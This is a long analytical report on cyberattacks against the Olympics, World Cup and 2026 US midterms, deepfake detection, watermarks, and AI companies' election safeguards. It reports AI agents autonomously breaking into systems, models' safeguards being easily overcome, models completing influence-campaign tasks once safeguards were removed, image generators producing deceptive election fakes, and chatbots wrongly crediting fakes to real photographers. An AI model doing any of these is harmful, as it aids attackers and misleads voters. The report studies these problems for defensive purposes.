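The attack, known as Olympic Destroyer after the malware the hackers used, struck on 9 February 2018 during the opening ceremony in PyeongChang, South Korea. Unit 42 reports that the Wi-Fi at the ceremony, the Olympic website, the ticketing system and drones meant for the broadcast stopped working. The malware was a wiper, a program that makes computers unusable by destroying their data. It contained logins for 44 PyeongChang accounts, which helped it spread, and the hackers compromised more than 300 systems.

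The ceremony went ahead, and technicians restored the services in about 12 hours. They did much of the work overnight, when no competitions were under way. The same failure during a morning full of competitions would have been much harder to handle. Unit 42 now advises organisers to be able to recover from isolated backups within four hours, though even that would be too slow to save most opening ceremonies.

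The hackers seem to have reached the organisers partly through a supplier. Recorded Future found that the versions of the malware aimed at the Games' IT provider had timestamps five minutes earlier than those aimed at the organisers.

The attackers also planted false clues. Parts of the code resembled tools used by North Korean and Chinese groups, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then examined a block of data that programming tools automatically write into a finished program and that can serve as a fingerprint. It exactly matched the block in earlier North Korean malware but did not fit the rest of the program, so someone had probably copied it in. Athletes from the two Koreas had marched together at the ceremony, and a mistaken accusation that week could have done serious diplomatic harm.

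American officials told reporters within weeks that Russia was responsible. The British government publicly blamed a unit of Russian military intelligence in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the ceremony. The hackers did this without generative AI, but they were skilled, worked for a state and had prepared for months.

### The record from Paris to the midterms

| Event | Reported attempts | Reported successes | Known effect on the event |
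|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Olympics, 26 July to 11 August 2024 | 141 security events of all kinds | 22 | No competition disrupted |
| Milano Cortina Olympics, February 2026 | 12,963 DDoS attacks on Italy around the Games, and a campaign against more than 120 targets | Some peripheral websites went down | No competition disrupted |
| Football World Cup, June and July 2026 | No comparable public count | No major one | No major disruption |
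| US midterms, 3 November 2026 | Attempts to hack one election office's services, and five traffic spikes at a drop box map | None reported by that night | Voting continued |

ANSSI has published three totals of cyber events for 2024, which differ because they cover different periods and targets. During the Paris Olympics, it recorded 119 events with little effect and 22 incidents in which attackers succeeded against a computer system, according to Tech Monitor. It counted 548 events from 8 May to 8 September, a period that includes the Paralympics. ANSSI's *Panorama de la cybermenace 2024* (2025) gives 4,386 events for the whole year, including attacks on organisations that had nothing to do with the Games.

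ANSSI recorded about eight events a day during the Olympics and about four a day in the rest of the four-month period. Denial-of-service attacks were even more concentrated then. About a third of the events during the Olympics were outages, and Cyber Daily reported that denial-of-service attacks caused over half of those, compared with a quarter of outages over the full four months. These figures imply that at least a third of the outages caused by denial-of-service attacks occurred during the Olympics, which made up a seventh of the period.

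Eviden's 850 incident tickets for the Games came from 50 billion logged "cyber events", according to InCyber. The organisers of the Tokyo Games reported more than 450 million blocked attempts. Totals this large consist mostly of routine network activity and automatic probes, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous the attackers were.

Some of the attacks on Paris succeeded. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, hit about 40 museums and the Grand Palais, which was hosting Olympic events. Security Intelligence credited the French authorities with containing it quickly. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, an Iranian group broke into a French company that runs digital signs but failed to display pictures attacking the participation of Israeli athletes.

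**Milano Cortina.** Apart from the campaign against hotels and consulates, the main record of attacks comes from NETSCOUT, which sells DDoS protection and counted DDoS attacks across all of Italy. *Cortina Winter Games Were a Top Target for Cyber Criminals*, by Sim, reports that NETSCOUT's count rose from about 300 attacks a day in the two and a half weeks before the Games to 720 a day between 6 and 23 February. Attacks were up 181% on 2025.

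The attacks peaked on 24 February, with 2,281 that day, after the Games had ended. Some attackers therefore either did not care about stopping the sport or had other reasons to attack Italy. Most attacks flooded their targets with simple network traffic, a method that dates from the 1990s.

Intel 471's *Winter Olympics 2026* (2026) reports that the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) claimed to have attacked the Lithuanian, Polish and Spanish Olympic committees and Milan's Malpensa Airport. Italian authorities said they had stopped the attacks without notable effects. Hackers tend to exaggerate such attacks and governments have reasons to play them down, but passengers would have noticed a long outage of the airport's systems. In the same week, an arson attack on the railway between Bologna and Venice disrupted travel for several hours, a greater effect than any known cyberattack had.

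Unit 42 considered disruptive intrusions highly likely at the 2026 World Cup and told organisers to plan for a wiper attack during a prominent ceremony, like the one at the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw a roughly even chance, which it defines as 40% to 59%, that hackers working for a state would try to disrupt the tournament.

The Canadian forecast was about attempted attacks, not successful ones, so the lack of any known major disruption does not refute it. The organisers do not appear to have published a breakdown like ANSSI's, so outsiders cannot tell whether capable hackers tried and failed or never tried.

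In June 2026, *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (Route Fifty, 2026) described a security firm's assessment that AI and digital attacks were pressing risks to the vote. On election day, 3 November, an election security centre reported only limited threats. *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also described five spikes in traffic to a state's ballot drop box map, probably the Washington State map that officials defended. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

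The 2024 election seems to have had more incidents. The Spokesman-Review reported that election officials recorded dozens of malicious or suspicious cyber incidents in the weeks before the vote, including phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and at least 227 bomb threats during the election. Callahan (2026) points out in *Hold Fast* that hackers have never changed a vote total in an American election. Voting systems are not connected to the internet, so hackers mostly attack the websites, email accounts and voter lists around them.

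Public accounts of all four events contain no clear evidence that anyone used AI to break into a system or flood a website. Such evidence is hard to find because a victim's logs may show thousands of rapid attempts, but these could come from either an ordinary script or an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out its own steps. Investigators can be more certain when they obtain the instructions the hacker gave the model, but victims rarely have those.

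### What AI adds to an attack

AI speeds up the search for weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says an attacker using AI can find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers therefore need less time to prepare, which matters when an event has a fixed date. The PyeongChang hackers worked for months, which gave defenders months to notice them. A group angered by a disqualification or a political speech in the week of an event may now have time to find a way in before it ends.

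With AI, attackers also need less skill. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The hacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. Many use older, freely available models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

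Security tests that AI companies ran in the summer of 2026 support this. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that in most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed logins.

A third advantage is that an attacker can try many targets at once. If each of n organisations has a probability p of leaving a usable weakness open, and the organisations are independent of one another, the chance that an attacker who examines all of them finds at least one way in is

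1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into any one organisation they examine. A hacker with time to examine only ten has about a 10% chance of getting into at least one. If AI agents can examine all of the nearly 500 organisations that ANSSI identified around the Paris Games, the chance is over 99%. If better security reduces the risk to each organisation to 0.1%, the agents' chance of getting into at least one falls to 39%.

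Those percentages are invented. To stop a ceremony, a hacker who has broken into a caterer's email still has to find a route to something the event needs before anyone notices. AI may also add little to a simple flooding attack, whose strength depends mainly on how many machines the attacker controls.

### The rise in autumn 2026

For much of 2026, AI's ability to find software flaws grew faster than the number of attacks. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but by late September cyberattacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the day of the US midterms, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen the increase in known flaws lead to a matching increase in attacks that exploit them.

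Three weeks later, on 24 November, NCSC officials wrote that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. The attackers were using software, designed for authorised security tests, that directs an AI model through the stages of an attack. Some victims suffered outages and others found intruders in their systems. Hackers reportedly used one of these tools in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

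It is hard to say how large the rise was, because it was described only as "marked". *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reported that some security companies lacked the staff to take on all the victims who approached them, though other companies disputed this. Attackers did not cause every failure that autumn. Johnson notes that the outages worrying American policymakers at the time seemed to come partly from the rush to repair flaws that AI had found.

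The NCSC also wrote that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it had seen. This means installing updates, protecting logins and removing forgotten systems from the internet. The attacks were also easy to detect, because an AI agent that tries every possible way in generates a lot of conspicuous activity. That activity should stand out even more during a change freeze.

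According to the NCSC, good practice can stop the attacks, and the victims it heard from had evidently not followed enough of it. This is encouraging for a single well-run organisation, but less so for an event that depends on hundreds of organisations. A World Cup organiser can update its own servers, but it cannot easily check every hotel, transport company and temporary supplier in 16 cities. The NCSC also warned that later tools may be harder to detect.

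The models are also improving quickly. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test system for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC called this a significant step up in capability, and told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Organisers would find it hard to install updates that quickly during a change freeze.

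### Why has nothing worse happened?

ANSSI (2025) credits the two years of continuous preparation before the Paris Games. Unit 42 goes further, saying that the attacks failed to disrupt competition only because preparation had begun years earlier. That can't be confirmed, because there is no way to see how the same Games would have gone without it. The better argument for preparation is that attackers succeeded against 22 systems during the Olympics without stopping any competition. Either the organisers had kept the essential systems separate, or their staff caught the intruders in time, or the intruders had no interest in disrupting the sport.

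The 2026 midterms are a rough test because part of the usual preparation was missing. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that CISA, which had run a war room for every federal election since 2018, would be largely absent on election day. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016.

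Even so, voting went smoothly in 2026, so federal help was not essential on election day, though it might have been in a serious attack. Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) attributes the result to planning by election staff and to safeguards such as paper ballots, most of which did not depend on CISA. Verified Voting campaigns for paper ballots, and it issued the statement on election night, before any audits. But its explanation is plausible, because an attack that takes a website offline cannot change paper ballots.

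Another explanation, which fits Milano Cortina best, is that the attackers who turned up were weak. Intel 471 found that activity by state hackers was muted compared with earlier Olympics, and most visible attacks were short floods of traffic. NoName057(16) relies on volunteers, whom it pays in cryptocurrency. By 9 February, three days after the opening, it was already claiming attacks on Denmark.

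These attackers used weak methods, but some of those who might have attacked are more capable. American indictments allege that an organisation set up for the Kremlin created NoName057(16) and chose its targets. Russia's military hackers presumably still have the skills they showed in 2018, but Intel 471 judged that they were concentrating on the war in Ukraine and on Europe's support for Kyiv. If Moscow's priorities changed, they could attack an event, and its organisers would probably get no warning.

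Many capable criminals also have little reason to stop an event. In 2023, a gang locked the French Rugby Federation's systems three months before the Rugby World Cup. That timing fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which such criminals gain little by waiting.

Hackers may also have done more damage than anyone has disclosed. Undisclosed disruption is unlikely, however, because spectators notice when gates do not open, and voters notice when a polling place cannot find their names. An organiser could still hide the cause of such a failure for a while.

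Theft and secret access are harder to rule out. Intel 471 could not exclude the possibility that Russian state hackers had gained a lasting foothold in organisations involved in the Winter Olympics. Attacks can also come to light late. The rise that the NCSC announced on 24 November had begun before the midterms, but on election day officials were still saying that the expected increase had not appeared. With CISA largely absent, fewer people in the United States were collecting reports from thousands of election offices, so some of the apparent calm on 3 November may be due to incidents going uncounted.

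Preparation probably explains why the intrusions in Paris did so little harm, while a lack of serious attackers is the more convincing explanation for Milano Cortina. The figures now public are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Organisers would have to publish how many attacks there were, how far each intruder got and what stopped them.

The record also contains little evidence about the AI agents that attackers began using widely in September 2026. Of the events examined here, only the midterms have taken place since then, and an American election is unusually hard to stop with a cyberattack because thousands of separate offices run it and most voters use paper. An Olympic ceremony, by contrast, depends on a few shared systems and has to start on time, but no Olympics or men's football World Cup has taken place since then.

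## Can a fake be identified and corrected before the deadline?

A crashed website is obvious within minutes, but a deepfake can circulate for hours before anyone who can correct it sees it. Officials have a good chance of correcting it in time if they can check the claim directly, such as whether a polling place is open, but much less chance if they must first prove that AI made the clip. Detection software makes too many mistakes on social media clips to prove this on its own, and signed metadata and watermarks help only when the fake carries them.

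### One clip, two hours before the polls close

Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* describes a scenario that US election officials were preparing for in 2026. A short AI-made video shows armed people arguing outside a polling place, and its text claims that police have closed the site. Suppose a resident sends such a clip to a county election office at 6 p.m., two hours before voting ends.

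Officials may never see a fake clip, because people often share them in private groups that officials and researchers cannot search. During India's 2024 election, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit let the public forward suspicious audio and video to a WhatsApp number, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). A tipline like this can collect clips from private chats, but only if someone who receives a clip doubts it.

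Staff then have to examine the clip, contact the people or the place it shows, publish an answer and ask the platform to act. Few public records show how long each of these steps took for a single fake, but the cases in earlier sections give times for parts of the process.

| What happened | Time taken | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The person shown denied the fake | Hours at most | Zelensky deepfake, 2022 |
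| Officials warned the public | About a day | New Hampshire robocall, 2024 |
| Fact-checkers published a first check | Four days (median) | Rumours around the 2022 US midterms |
| A fake livestream ended after a viewer's warning | 7 hours 11 minutes | Fake Tesla event, 2024 |
| Hosts removed a fake website | 12 hours (average) | Check Point's removal requests, 2026 |

Zelensky gave the fastest answer because he already knew he had not surrendered and needed no laboratory analysis. Fact-checkers took days because they had to choose which rumours to examine and then gather evidence from other people. For the polling-place clip, the quickest check is therefore to phone the workers inside the building.

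### How detection software works and fails

Developers usually build a detector by training a neural network on large collections of genuine and fake media. The network learns to recognise traces that image generators leave, such as faint regular patterns in the pixels or an unnatural edge where a new face meets the original head. It scores each clip and labels it fake if the score passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

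A detector can fail on fakes from a generator that was not in its training data. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of existing test collections relied on methods more than three years old. One detector that scored 99% on a standard collection scored only 69% on clips from TikTok, YouTube and similar services.

People also add subtitles and logos to clips before posting them, which can make detectors less accurate. In one test by Yang and colleagues, subtitles on the images reduced a detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 72.6%, and visible logos reduced it to 65.8%. Retouching causes errors too: heavy skin smoothing raised the share of genuine faces that a detector called fake from 27% to 39%, and heavy face brightening raised the share of fakes it missed from 22% to 35%. A campaign that retouches its candidate's videos could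 therefore cause a detector to label them fake.

Compression, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, can remove the traces a detector needs. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that ordinary image compression could sharply weaken detectors. But *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that compressing political deepfakes from social media made little difference to most detectors, and suggests that the platforms had already compressed the files. If so, the traces are usually lost before an election office receives the clip, and the office can limit the loss only by finding an earlier copy.

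Small edits to a real photograph, such as changing the notice on a polling-place door, are also hard to catch. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind. It caught every image from some generators that produce a whole picture, but only 41% to 53% of images from four tools that replace part of a real one.

Regularly retraining a detector helps. Miyachi and Uys compared the November 2025 and April 2026 versions of their detector on images and videos from recent generators, and the newer version did better on both. But it had been trained on other material from those generators, so the test shows that retraining helps with known generators, not that the detector can recognise output from new ones.

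### How accurate are current detectors?

The table gives results for media that people had shared online and for a set of deliberately difficult images. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors and general AI models on 79 fake images and 21 genuine ones. Miyachi and Uys used images and videos that circulated in 2024.

| Detector and test | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
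|---|---|---|
| BitMind, videos, normal setting | 58% | 14% |
| BitMind, videos, strict setting | 24% | 1% |
| BitMind, images, strict setting | 58% | 1% |
| Neural Defend, difficult images | 99% | 14% (3 of 21) |
| Reality Defender, difficult images | 84% | 10% (2 of 21) |
| Hive, difficult images | 30% | 0% (0 of 21) |

The test included only 21 genuine images, so one more mistake would change a false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. That makes the last three rows a poor guide to which company's product is best, but they show how differently vendors balance missed fakes against false alarms. Another detector in the same test caught all 79 fakes but also called 19 of the 21 genuine images fake.

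Fakes are harder to detect in video than in images. Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools on 232 images and 173 videos from Purdue's database of political deepfakes, which also contains genuine media. The best tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly, but the three tools that handled video classified only 45% to 77% of the videos correctly. About 82% of the videos were fake, so labelling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three tools.

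Paying for a detector does not guarantee much better results. In an earlier test on the 2024 images that Miyachi and Uys also used, the best commercial tool was right 82% of the time. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reached 81% on the same images by adjusting a simple, publicly known method. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the source of those images, found that commercial tools were less accurate than human forensic analysts. But analysts take longer, and few county election offices employ one.

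### Most alarms can be false

Even a detector that is right 95% of the time can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. In this invented example, an election desk scans 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. The detector is right about 95% of both the fake and the genuine clips, so it flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine clips.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 95 | 5 | 100 |
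| Genuine clips | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged clips, about 16%, are fake. The detector wrongly flags a small share of genuine clips, but genuine clips outnumber fakes 99 to 1.

With two hours left, the desk cannot check all 590 flagged clips, which would take about 98 hours of work at ten minutes each. Five people could check 60 before the polls close and would expect to find about ten fakes. They should begin with clips that are spreading quickly and could stop someone from voting, whatever score the detector gives them. Publishing all the flagged clips as fakes would wrongly accuse the people who posted the 495 genuine ones.

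BitMind's measured results on video would make the desk's job harder. At the strict setting, BitMind would flag about 123 clips, of which 24 would be fake, and miss the other 76 of the 100 fakes. At the normal setting, it would catch 58 fakes but also flag about 1,360 genuine clips, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

The detector's flags are right more often when the desk examines only clips that someone has already reported, because a much larger share of those are fake. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps journalists check suspected deepfakes, found that about a third of the cases it received in 2024 involved politicians dismissing genuine material as AI-made. If the other two-thirds were fake, the 95% detector's flags would be right 97% of the time.

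With BitMind's normal video results, about 89% of flags on such clips would be correct, but nearly half of the clips the detector cleared would be fake. If an official announced that software "found no signs of AI" in a clip, it would be only slightly more likely to be real than fake. These figures assume that reported clips are about as hard to classify as those in the test.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

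Provenance data can establish where a file came from without anyone having to guess from its pixels. The main standard for signed provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or an AI program attaches a record of how it made the file and signs it with a secret digital key. The signature covers both the record and the picture, so software can detect later changes to either.

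This metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some social media services discard it when they process an upload. Genuine photographs can therefore lack metadata, so the election office can infer almost nothing from its absence.

Google's SynthID watermark consists of slight changes that the generator makes throughout an image, which people cannot see but a matching tool can recognise. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company began adding SynthID to its images that year, in addition to C2PA metadata, because the watermark can survive a screenshot, while the metadata can hold more information about the file.

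Google had put the watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to 3rd and Lamar (2026), and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs planned to adopt it. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that generators whose makers do not take part produce unmarked fakes. Biometric Update, citing the US standards agency NIST, notes that watermarks too are often lost as files move between platforms.

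A mark is therefore useful mainly when someone finds it. If the polling-place video carries one, the office can learn within a minute or so that an AI tool made or altered it, so looking for marks is a sensible first technical check, before using any detector. Staff still have to look at the picture, because a genuine photograph tidied up with an AI tool may carry a mark too.

Staff may also have to try several tools. OpenAI's public checker looks for SynthID marks from OpenAI's own products. A California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires large AI companies to mark the media their tools generate and to offer a free way of checking it. But the law doesn't require one company's tool to read another's mark, as Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, explained in an interview in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US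 Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Compliance Week reported that several platforms had not yet supplied a checker. An election office should find and test the available checkers weeks before the vote.

### Can a chatbot tell?

Many people will ask a chatbot whether a suspicious picture is real. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center showed popular chatbots AI-made election images, audio and video and asked whether they were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most gave the wrong answer, even about images they had generated. Norden said some chatbots linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers, which would make a false answer more persuasive.

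The chatbots failed again in October, after the California law had taken effect. Ahmed (2026) explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most of them do not look for the digital labels the law requires. Companies could fix this without inventing a better detector, at least for images that still carry a label their chatbot can read.

Chatbots had done better in Lin and colleagues' test a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified about 85% of the political images and 69% of the videos. But those fakes had already circulated, and fact-checkers or news outlets had examined them. Lin and colleagues suggest that searching the web helped the paid chatbots. The Brennan Center's images were new, so there was no published answer to find. Deshmukh and colleagues also used images without published answers, and the best of the seven general AI models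 they tested caught only 52% of the fakes.

Chatbots that had been wrong about a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned Green Party video gave correct answers after Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published its checks. A chatbot can help spread a correction, but somebody else has to produce it first, and at 6 p.m. on election day that may not have happened yet.

Chatbots are also unreliable at verifying genuine pictures. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked them to confirm that each was real and identify its place, date and source. Columbia Journalism Review reported that such tools often get these checks wrong during protests, conflicts and disasters.

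### Correcting the claim without proving the clip is fake

The county office can respond to the polling-place video without knowing whether AI made it. Once workers at the polling place confirm that it is open and calm, the office can publish that with the time and the closing hour. The same answer works if the video is genuine footage from another city. The office could have it ready within minutes, while a forensic analyst might still be looking for a better copy of the clip.

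This works for claims about when, where and how to vote, and for a false report that a candidate has withdrawn, but not for a supposed secret recording, such as the Slovak one, because a denial alone cannot disprove it.

Authorities can warn people before a fake appears. Ukraine's did so before the false Zelensky video, but that video was too crude to show how much the warning helped.

A specific warning is probably more useful than a general one. If an office tells voters in October that it never phones people about their identity documents, a voter who gets such a call can reject it at once without analysing the voice. A general message that any video may be fake gives voters nothing to check. It may also help a politician dismiss a genuine recording.

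Fear limits what any warning can achieve. Biometric Update points out that voters who suspect a violent video is fake may still stay at home because that seems safer. They need confirmation that the polling place is safe now, which a deepfake warning issued a month earlier cannot provide.

Ahmed names the local or county election office as the most reliable source of information about casting a ballot. Voters who already know its website and phone number can check a rumour without waiting for a journalist to notice it. A local office also depends less on national politics. Norden told Hendrix that many broken links in the chatbots' answers led to federal pages, and that the Trump administration had taken down a lot of those pages and had itself spread falsehoods about elections.

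An official statement is fast, but it has to reach the people who saw the fake. In the formula for votes affected by a late fake, only corrections that arrive in time reduce the total. Biometric Update observes that corrections are usually impersonal text and rarely match the original's emotional force or reach. The office can improve its chances of reaching people by arranging beforehand for local radio stations, candidates of all parties and community groups to pass on its messages. It can also ask the resident who found the clip to post its answer in the group where the clip appeared.

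**Community notes** let users of X and some other platforms add context to a misleading post. The public generally sees a note only after enough contributors who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. This requirement protects against one-sided notes, but it takes time, and agreement may come slowest on the partisan claims that matter most before a vote.

Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, told Biometric Update that notes "cannot keep up" and that few people who see a deepfake will learn it is probably fake. His company sells deepfake detection, so he has an interest in that conclusion, and he gave no figures. The delay is still a good reason not to rely on notes in the last two hours. A note also stays with the post it corrects, so it does not reach someone who receives a copy of the video in a private chat.

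**Rapid-response groups.** Journalists need outside experts to assess a secret recording or a genuine clip whose authenticity is disputed. In March 2023 WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects local journalists and fact-checkers with media forensics specialists. It has since handled cases in countries including India, Mexico, Ghana, Ukraine and Venezuela. About 40 experts took part in the pilot, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

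Four of the six high-impact cases that the group investigated in depth during the pilot were audio fakes. Shirin Anlen, who manages the project, told GIJN that these seemed the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. A sound recording has no faces, shadows or street signs to compare with pictures, so analysts have less to check. Wojciak and anlen (2025) wrote at the end of that year that the ability to detect and respond to AI deceptions was still falling behind.

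These groups also defend genuine evidence. During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, the camp of Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's vice-presidential candidate, dismissed footage as fake. Two of the teams examining it used detection tools and found no sign of tampering, and WITNESS treated the footage as authentic, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025). His camp then fell silent. It mattered that several teams examined the footage, because software finding no tampering is weak evidence by itself.

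WITNESS's cases show that experts can sometimes resolve a dispute, but not how often they can answer within two hours. A newsroom should therefore contact such a group before the final week and agree how to send it the best available copy of a file. Editors should also decide in advance what to publish if the experts have no answer in time. They can report the denial, say that nobody has verified the recording, and avoid playing it to people who have not heard it.

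## What do AI companies change before an election, and does it work?

Many voters ask a chatbot whether a polling place is open, though county election offices know best, and anyone can make a fake image with a commercial image generator. Because election dates are known in advance, AI companies can change their chatbots and image generators beforehand. Before the US midterms of November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked to connect their chatbots to official voting data, and OpenAI stopped its image generator from producing realistic scenes of election fraud.

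Outside testers confirmed that OpenAI's change worked for that kind of picture. But they found that in October, about one in seven chatbot answers on how to vote was wrong or out of date. Anthropic, which published the most detailed tests of its own, had not measured whether such answers were correct.

### What the companies announced

By 20 October, ChatGPT was using data from Democracy Works, a non-partisan organisation that works with state and local officials to compile registration deadlines, polling places and voting rules. After the polls closed, ChatGPT would also show live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI refused political advertisements and banned customers from using its tools to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns could still use the tools for translation, planning and everyday writing.

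OpenAI's ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of a realistic scene when a user asks for an image of election interference, or one that might discourage voting. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) gives long queues at a polling place as an example. Someone can still post the cartoon with a false caption, but it won't look like a real photograph.

OpenAI also opened an Election Operations Center, which it planned to keep running until officials had counted all the votes. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that the centre's main job was to stop OpenAI's models from acting on their own in harmful ways and people from misusing them. The plan to stay open after election day made sense, because many false claims about an election begin after the vote. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such a centre works, because it succeeds mostly by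 stopping fakes before the public sees them.

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, does not generate images, audio or video, so the company's measures concerned text. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) announced in April that people who asked Claude about voter registration or polling places would see a banner linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. In October, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that the company would also add Democracy Works data and live results to Claude.

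Google announced a similar plan on 9 September (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). It promised official voting data and Associated Press results in its search engine and Gemini chatbot. Users could ask whether an image was made with AI, and the software would look for Google's SynthID watermark. Google also said it was adding protections against misleading election images, and it required political advertisers to disclose synthetic content.

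Some of these changes came late for people who needed help voting. Texas and several other states stop registering voters about four weeks before an election, so accurate answers about registration were no use there by 20 October. Claude's state-by-state answers on polling places and identification were due later that month, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). By the end of October, tens of millions of Americans had already voted.

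Other companies published less. In June, Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) found that Meta's election plan covered labels and advertising on its social networks but not safeguards for its chatbot, Meta AI. Perplexity's 2024 election information page was no longer active. Microsoft did not seem to have updated the several commitments it made before the 2024 election. By November, Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, had published no policy for the midterms, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

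### What Anthropic tested

In April, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 600 election-related prompts. Half were harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and half were legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. The models were supposed to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Opus responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Sonnet to all but one (99.8%).

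These are strong results for single requests, but 300 harmful prompts are too few to rule out rare failures. Even with no failures in 300 prompts, the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 1%.

Both models did worse in simulated influence operations, where the supposed operator worked towards a harmful goal over several messages, as a real one might. Opus responded appropriately in 94% of cases and Sonnet in 90%. An operator can also try again, and if each attempt independently has a 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 46%. With a 10% chance per attempt, it is 65%. On the public service, however, Anthropic adds further instructions and monitoring, and repeated attempts give it more chances to notice the account.

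Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, each completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. These results suggest that the safeguards were preventing something the models could partly do.

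Real misuse seems to have been rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September and found that about 0.51% of those in the United States concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or roughly one in 250 of the election conversations. The estimate is rough because it rests on only about five conversations, and it omits harmful requests disguised well enough to pass as legitimate.

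OpenAI's investigators caught an Iranian operation that autumn. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI stopped the effort, but legitimate outlets had already published some of the material.

### Can image generators still make election fakes?

In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center, a law institute, asked six image generators to make deceptive election pictures, and all six produced some. The pictures included a person stuffing postal ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

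Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026) repeated the tests in October and found real improvement only at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that two generators had made convincing fakes easier to produce and the others had changed little.

| Image generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
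| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Drew cartoons, or refused |
| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
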